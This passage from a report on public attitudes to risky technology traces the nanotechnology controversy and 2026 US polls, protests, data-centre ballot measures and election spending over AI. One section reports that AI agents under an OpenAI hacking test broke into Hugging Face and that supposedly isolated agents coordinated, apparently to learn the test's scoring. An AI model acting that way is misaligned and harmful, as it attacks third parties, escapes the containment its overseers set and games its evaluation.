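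Rip also thought nanotechnologists saw far more fear in the public than surveys found, a condition he called "nanophobia-phobia". His best example was the widespread worry among insiders that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash. No studio has made the film, so nobody can check that forecast, but millions of people had already bought Crichton's books without turning against the kinds of laboratories they depict.

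Rip was right that scientists had treated a single controversy as a law of public behaviour. The anthropologist Chris Toumey had made a similar point in *Narratives for Nanotech*, which asks how people choose which past story to project onto a new technology. They choose according to the features they consider essential, so they disagree about what to expect. Anyone who uses GM food to predict the reaction to an intelligence explosion faces the same problem.

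The nanotechnologists may still have been right to worry, even though little protest followed. A forecast of protest can prevent the protest by leading companies to behave more carefully and governments to pay for safety research. Both happened, partly out of fear of repeating the GM controversy.

### Where people did react

In May 2005 a handful of protesters took off most of their clothes in a Chicago branch of Eddie Bauer, a chain that sold stain-resistant "nano" trousers. The protest got some amused press coverage and had no visible effect on trouser sales.

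France had the most serious opposition. In June 2006, about 1,000 people marched in Grenoble, which has a large cluster of electronics laboratories, against the opening of Minatec, a nanotechnology research centre. In October 2009, the government began a national debate of 17 public meetings, and a Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre urged people to disrupt it. The group argued that the state had already decided to fund nanotechnology and that taking part in the debate meant accepting that decision. Protesters prevented the Grenoble meeting, and the organisers cancelled several others or moved them behind closed doors.

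In August 2011, a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group whose name roughly means "Individuals Tending towards the Wild" said it had sent the bomb because of the institute's work on nanotechnology. In its manifesto, the group praised Kaczynski and warned of grey goo. Its members were among the very few people who believed the radical warning and acted on it. The attack fits Hughes's argument that apocalyptic beliefs are dangerous even when they are rare.

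The first protests therefore came nearly 20 years after Drexler's warning, and the bombs 25 years after. Neither slowed research much. Governments adopted some modest rules. From late 2006, Berkeley, California, required companies to report the nanoparticles they used. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council had once halted recombinant DNA research, the health department considered a similar rule in 2008 and advised against it. Since 2013, France has required companies to register nanomaterials, and the EU has required cosmetics labels to identify them.

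### Explaining the quiet

The simplest explanation is that the machines Drexler described were never built. Nobody could point to an assembler or say when one would exist, and most prominent chemists said they were impossible. Berg and his colleagues had stopped work over recombinant DNA, but no group of nanotechnologists did so over grey goo, so the public had little reason to believe in it.

That explains why people did not protest against assemblers, but not why they ignored nanoparticles, which existed and might have been harmful. In March 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. The ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. The makers withdrew the spray, and German officials later concluded that it contained no nanoparticles. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused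 inflammation in mice similar to the early effects of asbestos. Harthorn reasonably worried that a scandal over one material might spread to the rest, but neither event caused such a scandal.

The backlash may have stayed small because people who bought nanotechnology products usually got something out of them, while GM soya mostly benefited farmers. The early products were mundane, such as sunscreens, tennis rackets, and socks with silver particles that kill odour-causing bacteria, but GM soya was mundane too, and the backlash against it closed a continent's market. Most of the early nanotechnology products also weren't food. Food companies had learned to be careful, and in 2010 a House of Lords committee criticised them for saying so little about their nanotechnology research. Campaigners also had no single ingredient for supermarkets to remove, since "nanotechnology" covered everything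 from computer chips to paint.

Organisers of early public engagement naturally prefer to credit it with keeping the backlash small. An American law of 2003 called for public discussion of nanotechnology, and researchers in several countries held citizens' juries and panels. These involved hundreds of people, perhaps a few thousand, in countries where tens of millions had never heard of the subject, so they cannot have reassured the public directly. They may have helped in other ways by giving campaigners a hearing and helping officials learn what people would object to. But France held one of the most ambitious public debates and also had the worst disruption, partly because the government had committed itself to the technology before the debate began.

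## How many people now think it possible

In 2006, four in ten Americans had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, only 4% said they had heard, read or seen nothing at all about AI, while 78% had heard at least a moderate amount. More than four in five had used AI in the previous month.

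Most people in other countries have heard of AI too. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, and in the typical country 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

But someone who has heard of a program that drafts emails may not have heard of superintelligence. The more useful polls ask whether AI might overtake people or destroy them, and most of those polls are American.

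### From 2018 to the superintelligence statement

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked people to imagine machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is less than a superintelligence but close enough to serve as a baseline. About as many people supported developing such machines (31%) as opposed it (27%). Asked how the machines would affect humanity, 26% expected a good result and 34% a bad one, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

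In 2018, few people outside places like LessWrong were discussing superintelligence, but one in eight Americans would pick an answer that mentioned extinction if a researcher offered it.

After ChatGPT appeared, pollsters began to ask more often. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That summer the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned polls from YouGov. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute also found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A month later, 63% said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

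In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Opinion polls therefore became part of the argument. The institute's own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it was proven safe and controllable.

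The same month, a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

### Five polls on extinction

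Besides Yahoo's, four polls covered the subject in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses one for the online magazine The Argument. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results of another, which Public First ran for Politico. The most quoted figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives that poll's dates and sample size. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the fourth, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post.

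| Poll | Dates | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
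| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

Most of the 40-point difference between the last two polls, taken two weeks apart, comes from which answers are counted rather than from a change in public opinion. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. If we count only the stronger answers, the figures from the three autumn polls are 38%, 37% and 33%. So roughly a third of American adults gave a strong answer in the autumn of 2026, and another quarter to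 a third gave a milder one if the pollster offered it.

People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, since someone can sensibly be very concerned about a 1% chance that everybody will die. If the last two polls describe the same public, at least 40% of Americans are concerned about human survival without seeing a high risk of extinction.

The gap between Yahoo's 53% in October 2025 and The Argument's 27% the following June is harder to explain, since both asked what was likely. The two pollsters probably offered different sets of answers, though Americans may instead have calmed down. The pollsters also interviewed different groups, one all adults and the other only registered voters.

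News reports can add to the confusion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Politico poll that asked about risk, not fear. The largest group within the 63% called the risk moderate.

Porter thought in 2025 that superintelligence did not fit existing party divisions. That was still partly true in mid-September 2026, when 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the shares were 34% and 43% respectively. In October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. By then President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, which may have widened the gap, but the two polls asked different questions and defined the parties differently.

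### Rogue machines or dangerous people

Someone who worries that AI threatens human survival may be imagining a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In response, 52% chose humans, 33% chose autonomous agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

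A forced choice between two fears understates the less common one, because people who have both can pick only one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, avoids this problem. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. So most people have some fear of autonomous AI, but it is the greater fear for only about a third. A superintelligence that escapes human control is one kind of autonomous AI, and an intelligence explosion is a narrower idea still.

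Answers to questions about stopping AI depend even more on wording. In the CBS poll, very few people thought AI should be stopped completely, since most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. A week later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's pollsters offered only a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause, probably because people who wanted AI to slow down were not given that option.

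The highest figure comes from a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Respondents gave up nothing by pressing an imaginary button, and they didn't have to consider any argument about China. Campaigners for a halt and lobbyists against it can therefore cite almost any level of support by choosing the poll.

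### Extinction without an explosion

None of the five extinction questions mentions recursive self-improvement. AI could in principle kill everyone through an engineered disease or an automated war without designing its own successor. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to go well would also answer that extinction is unlikely, and so be counted as unworried despite believing in the Singularity.

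One British poll came closer to asking about a Singularity. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 63% wanted to prohibit AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, which is a fair description of recursive self-improvement. But people can support a ban on something without expecting it to happen.

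The Blue Rose results also don't show how many people expect the futures they describe. Those are the futures that AI companies present as success, with extinction avoided. Even so, 65% of Americans rejected a world without work, 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist at all. These answers lend some support to the protest view, because people who dislike the successful outcome would still have a reason to object if researchers solved every safety problem.

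Pollsters seldom ask *when* people expect superhuman AI, although Bryson Gillette's survey had a section on timelines. Zhang and Dafoe asked in 2018, and the median respondent gave a 54% chance that what they called high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. Taken literally, this means at least half of Americans thought it would probably arrive much sooner than most AI researchers expected. But people who have no idea often give an answer close to 50%, and nothing suggests that those respondents made plans based on their forecast.

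Real respondents agree to early dates quite readily, perhaps because agreeing commits them to nothing. The invented table at the beginning of this report assumed that three quarters of the people who thought the Singularity possible would not expect it soon. In an earlier poll in March, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. So if most people drop out of the chain from hearing to acting, they do so at a later step, when a pollster asks what matters to them.

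### Unprompted concern

In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters conducted from 9 to 13 July, 2% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% made it their second choice. Counting both choices, 45% named the cost of living and 30% named political corruption. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, about ten times as many as named AI as either choice.

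Even this overstates how much people think about AI unprompted, because the pollsters gave them a list of sixteen issues that included it. Nine months earlier, Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) had asked nearly the same question with a list of fifteen issues that didn't include AI. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said that when his firm simply asks people what is on their minds, AI and data centres are not "rising to the top of the list", according to a news report carried by TechYes (2026).

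The Argument's poll links belief to salience in the same people. While 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% did the first without the second. That leaves about 2% who did both. In other words, more than nine in ten of the people who thought human extinction likely did not put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. And since 2% is only a third of 6%, most of the voters who did rank AI highly must have had some other reason, such as jobs. (With numbers this small, rounding could change the fractions a good deal.)

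Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought voters see the danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already made the most difference. Similarly, the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines once they had lost work to them. Jain compared AI to abortion, because polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 had not shown how badly the decision would hurt the Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI.

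AI seems to be becoming more important to people. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked it only 29th of 39 issues, but no other issue had risen as much. Chapman University in California also runs an annual survey of fears. Data collected in the spring put "AI harming the political process" third, at 51.9%, and "AI hurting the economy" seventh. These results can't show whether fear of AI has risen, because 2026 was the first year in which Chapman had asked about it, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. Yet when Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) discussed the results, the host asked whether AI was climbing the ranks, and her colleague agreed.

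By 2026 surveys were finding a lot of fear, which favours Yudkowsky's explanation of the smoke experiment, that people hide their worry, over Latané and Darley's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% told a live telephone interviewer that they were concerned. But embarrassment can't explain why people so rarely choose AI from a pollster's list of issues, since nobody they know is watching. They seem to believe in the danger to some extent but care more about food prices.

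Some may also feel there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Some Americans said much the same about the atomic bomb in 1946.

### July to September 2026

Several events in the summer of 2026 gave the public new reasons to think about losing control of AI. On 11–13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

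METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack independently. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Forecasts had dominated the debate since 1965, whereas this attack had actually happened, but people could still dismiss it as a badly run test in which nobody got hurt.

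Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Teslo attributes an estimate above 10% to Anthropic's head of alignment, presumably the same man. Outlets including CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered the story, according to SmarterArticles.

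On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea because he thought it would help China, and his rejection kept the argument in the news. Later that month he invited the companies' leaders to the White House to sign an agreement to police themselves.

In the 1970s people trusted the warning about recombinant DNA partly because the biologists were giving up their own experiments. Coxon made a similar sacrifice by resigning. An executive who warns about a product he is still selling is easier to suspect of advertising. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report on the Politico poll, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, says that about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings,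 while 26% called the warnings marketing. That is fairly generous, given that 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

The public certainly learned of Coxon's resignation that summer, but it is much less clear that more people came to believe in the danger. To show an increase, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before July and again after mid-September.

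In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% said so. The September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin for the change is about 5 points, so the true figure could have fallen by as much as 7 points or risen by as much as 3. A large increase is very unlikely. But the question was about daily life, and people can come to fear extinction from AI without changing their view of how useful it is day to day.

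When the same question was asked in April 2025, only 44% expected more harm than good, so pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years overall and 13 points among voters under 30.

Opinions about the pace of AI also changed little, and the share of people who thought it too fast may even have fallen. In August 2023, 72% of voters wanted AI to slow down. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, after the breach, the resignations and the executives' appeals, the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to the Los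 Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The events probably didn't reassure anyone. The drop of seven or eight points means very little, because the questions differed and YouGov conducted only the first two polls.

In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the human race. In 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that it might. These polls are the closest comparison available on human survival, and they suggest that about three quarters of Americans would have agreed that the danger was possible at any time since ChatGPT became popular, so there was little room for the events of 2026 to raise the figure.

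Stronger belief in the risk of extinction may have become more common. In 2018, only 12% chose the answer that mentioned extinction, whereas about a third saw a high or significant risk of it in the autumn of 2026. The questions were different, but the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real change in opinion. That change took place over eight years, however, and these polls can't show how much of it happened in the last few months. The Argument's 27% in June and Ipsos's 33% in October are consistent with a small rise after the summer, but also with no change, because the wording of these questions affects the answers so much.

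Even a sudden jump would have been hard to explain, because Coxon's resignation, the one-in-ten estimate and Amodei's essay came within five days of one another, during an election campaign in which candidates were already arguing about AI. Pollsters also respond to the news. Politico, CBS, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and ABC all published polls on the dangers of AI within about five weeks, so a newspaper reader could easily have mistaken an increase in polls for a surge in fear.

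The events could have affected salience more than belief, since salience had much more room to rise. Puck's 4% is a good baseline for testing this because its interviewers finished on 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also has a baseline. It repeated its February questions in June and July, finishing on 19 July, the day before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. If either group repeats its questions, a rise in salience would be the first good evidence that the warnings of 2026 made people care more about AI.

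## What people have done about it

Americans who feared AI in 2026 rarely ranked it among their most important issues, but some acted anyway. Marches against superintelligence drew a few hundred people each. Far more people opposed the data centres that companies wanted to build near their homes, and were much more successful.

### Marches against superintelligence

PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most capable AI systems, began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and 58 years after Good's paper. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban, and its members block office entrances. Police arrested three of them outside OpenAI in February 2025, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

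That September Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet joined the strike from outside Google DeepMind in London, according to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted.

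Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which held four demonstrations in San Francisco between March and November 2026. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), it at first demanded only that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others did. By September the marchers were also asking the city's mayor to declare an AI emergency and urging OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). On 14 November they asked Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports simultaneous rallies in about twenty cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with the aim of preventing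 superintelligence, took part in Washington.

In London, PauseAI marched in February with a new group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls it the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, though tiny compared with the city's marches for other causes. PauseAI's British branch marched again in November. Yeni Şafak reported that one marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, said AI could far surpass the human level within a year or two and that he knew this sounded "very crazy and very science fiction".

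Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Outside its headquarters, former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, or RSI. They included Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. Africanews' *US* (2026) quotes a placard reading "RSI - Really stupid idea". These protesters understood how an intelligence explosion would work and objected to it before it happened, as the protest view predicts. Members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Katja Grace, who had argued that a society can recognize a danger without a fire alarm, told KTVU at the protest that giving AI systems more power was very dangerous.

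The crowd counts are rough. Financial Express put the July march at about 400 people, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives "over 200", citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*. On 19 November, about three dozen people had gathered in San Francisco by 11:00, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarizes the *Guardian*'s report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* says more than 100 came.

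| Date in 2026 | City | Turnout | Source of the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer (organisers claimed 500 over the day) |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi |
| 11 July | San Francisco | 200 to 400 | Hindustan Times, Financial Express |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Dozens | Africanews |
| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | La Nación |
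| 14 November | Paris | About 100 | Organisers |
| November | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| 19 November | San Francisco | 36 to more than 100 | UA.News, IBTimes UK |
| 19 November | New York | About 30 | UA.News |

London's crowds had grown from a few dozen in the summer of 2025. San Francisco's did not grow after July, even though the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the executives' appeals for a slowdown all became known later. The September march was on a Thursday, which may have kept people away, but 14 November was a Saturday, like 11 July. San Francisco's turnout therefore provides no evidence that the warnings of 2026 made more people willing to march.

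### One marcher in 34,000

In a late September Quinnipiac poll, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The United States has about 270 million adults, so this implies about 103 million people.

If all of the roughly twenty cities that held rallies on 14 November had been American, and each had drawn 150 people as San Francisco did, the total would have been 3,000, or one marcher for every 34,000 very concerned adults. The real American total was probably lower because several of the cities were abroad, though New York or Washington might have drawn a bigger crowd than San Francisco. Counting San Francisco alone gives one in about 680,000.

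The ratio measures one kind of action on one day. It leaves out people who wrote to their representatives or gave money, and people who would have marched if there had been a march nearby. Some very concerned people may also have opposed the treaty. Saying "very concerned" to an interviewer takes little effort, so the 103 million surely includes many people with no strong feelings.

Those limits apply to other causes too, so it helps to compare AI with one of them. In March 2026, according to KTVU's *No Kings Day draws estimated 9M protesters nationwide*, organisers estimated that nine million people demonstrated against the Trump administration on a single weekend, when 36% of Americans approved of the president. At most 173 million adults did not approve, so about one in 19 of them turned out. If the organisers' estimate was twice the true number, the share was one in 38, which is still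 nearly a thousand times the generous figure for AI.

The low priority voters give AI only partly explains why so few people have protested. In The Argument's poll, about 2% of voters both thought human extinction from AI was likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is several million people, and almost none of them have protested either.

### Data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems and host most other internet services. People who live near a proposed one usually object to its effect on their electricity bills, its water use and its noise. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* reports that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community in March 2026, mainly for those three reasons. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites an August survey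 in which 75% opposed one.

Some opponents also see a question of fairness. Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, challenged the pollution from a data centre built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national movement to their campaign, which it treats as part of an older struggle over who benefits from industry and who has to live beside it.

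Local opposition was already stopping data centre projects in 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project run by a security company, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion was blocked. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. These figures are the announced values of whole projects, some of which had other problems or later went ahead. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, but the developer carried on with plans to build it outside the city limits.

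On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Other counts of the measures range from fewer than 40 to 47, partly because people disagree about which ones to include.

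Only some of these measures were outright bans. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed theirs with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Others were moratoria, some as short as 180 days, or applied only to data centres above a certain size. In the Midwest the most common limit was 25 megawatts of electrical demand. This would still exclude the largest AI data centres, which need hundreds of megawatts.

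Voters cast 265,967 ballots on these measures, and 77% of them favoured restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. That is about 205,000 votes, more than a thousand for every person who marched in San Francisco eleven days later. The comparison makes the data centre campaign look stronger than it was, because its supporters were already in the polling booth and only had to mark one more box. But this ease also helped the campaign succeed, since a voter in Urbana, like a shopper who leaves GM biscuits on the shelf, could act on a mild objection with almost no effort.

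### Jobs and copyright

People whose work AI threatens have mostly used strikes and lawsuits. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Neither dispute was about stopping companies from building more capable systems.

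A movement over jobs could be much larger, since 70% of Americans said in a March Quinnipiac poll that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. So far, people who fear for their jobs have mostly joined other groups' marches as individuals.

### Have the movements joined?

Campaigners have tried to unite people with different worries about AI. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the February march in London that people worried about safety, labour, democracy and art had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Frieda Lurken, who founded Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson and had earlier co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, said there was no need to choose between present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios". In San Francisco, marchers complained about rents, redundancies and data centres' energy use, as well as the risk of extinction.

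The protesters were less united on 19 November. Those in New York carried flags saying "STOP TECH OLIGARCHS" and "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR" (ICE is the federal immigration police). According to Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*, their main complaint was that pension funds would have to buy shares in companies like Anthropic and would lose workers' savings if the boom ended. In San Francisco, Coxon said it didn't matter whether people invested, because the urgent thing was to stop recursive self-improvement.

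The alliance therefore exists among activists, at marches of a few hundred people. The hundreds of thousands who voted against data centres have not obviously joined it. They voted on megawatts and planning rules, and someone who expects AI to do nothing worse than raise their electricity bill would have voted the same way as someone who expects it to cause extinction.

People who want to stop superintelligence have some reason to be pleased with these votes, because AI companies need data centres to train larger models. They also have reason to be careful, because if companies build data centres that are quiet, use little water and pay for their own power stations, most neighbours might lose interest, as Americans did after the test ban treaty reduced fallout.

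### The midterm elections

AI became an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won control of Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the sitting Republican senator "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him 50% to 45%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate halt to new data centres in Texas and became the state's first Democratic governor in 31 years. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own product might kill everyone.

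Slade and colleagues, who write for an outlet that campaigns against large companies, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium on data centres. But they did not say how many such candidates lost, so the count can't show whether the position won votes.

In an exit poll for NBC, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In July, when likely voters had to choose their top two issues from a list of sixteen, only 4% chose AI. Both results can be right, because the exit poll question was specifically about AI and data centres, and most voters can truthfully call several things a major factor. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) concluded from the polls that voters still did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide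 their vote.

Republicans had other troubles. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Data centres probably helped Democrats in a few places, notably Ohio, but there is no good way to separate their effect from a national swing that also carried Texas and South Carolina.

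### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors paid for campaigns for and against regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants one light set of national rules to replace state laws. Public First supports stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million its fund raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

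| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when it appeared. The success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. According to HR NEWS, which summarised an analysis by the Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

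Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's AI safety law. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. But his defeat angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, withdrew a second donation of the same size.

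The industry had less success in November. Its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". The candidates the industry backed did not always agree with it, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but came out in favour of state regulation.

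### Laws, and resistance to them

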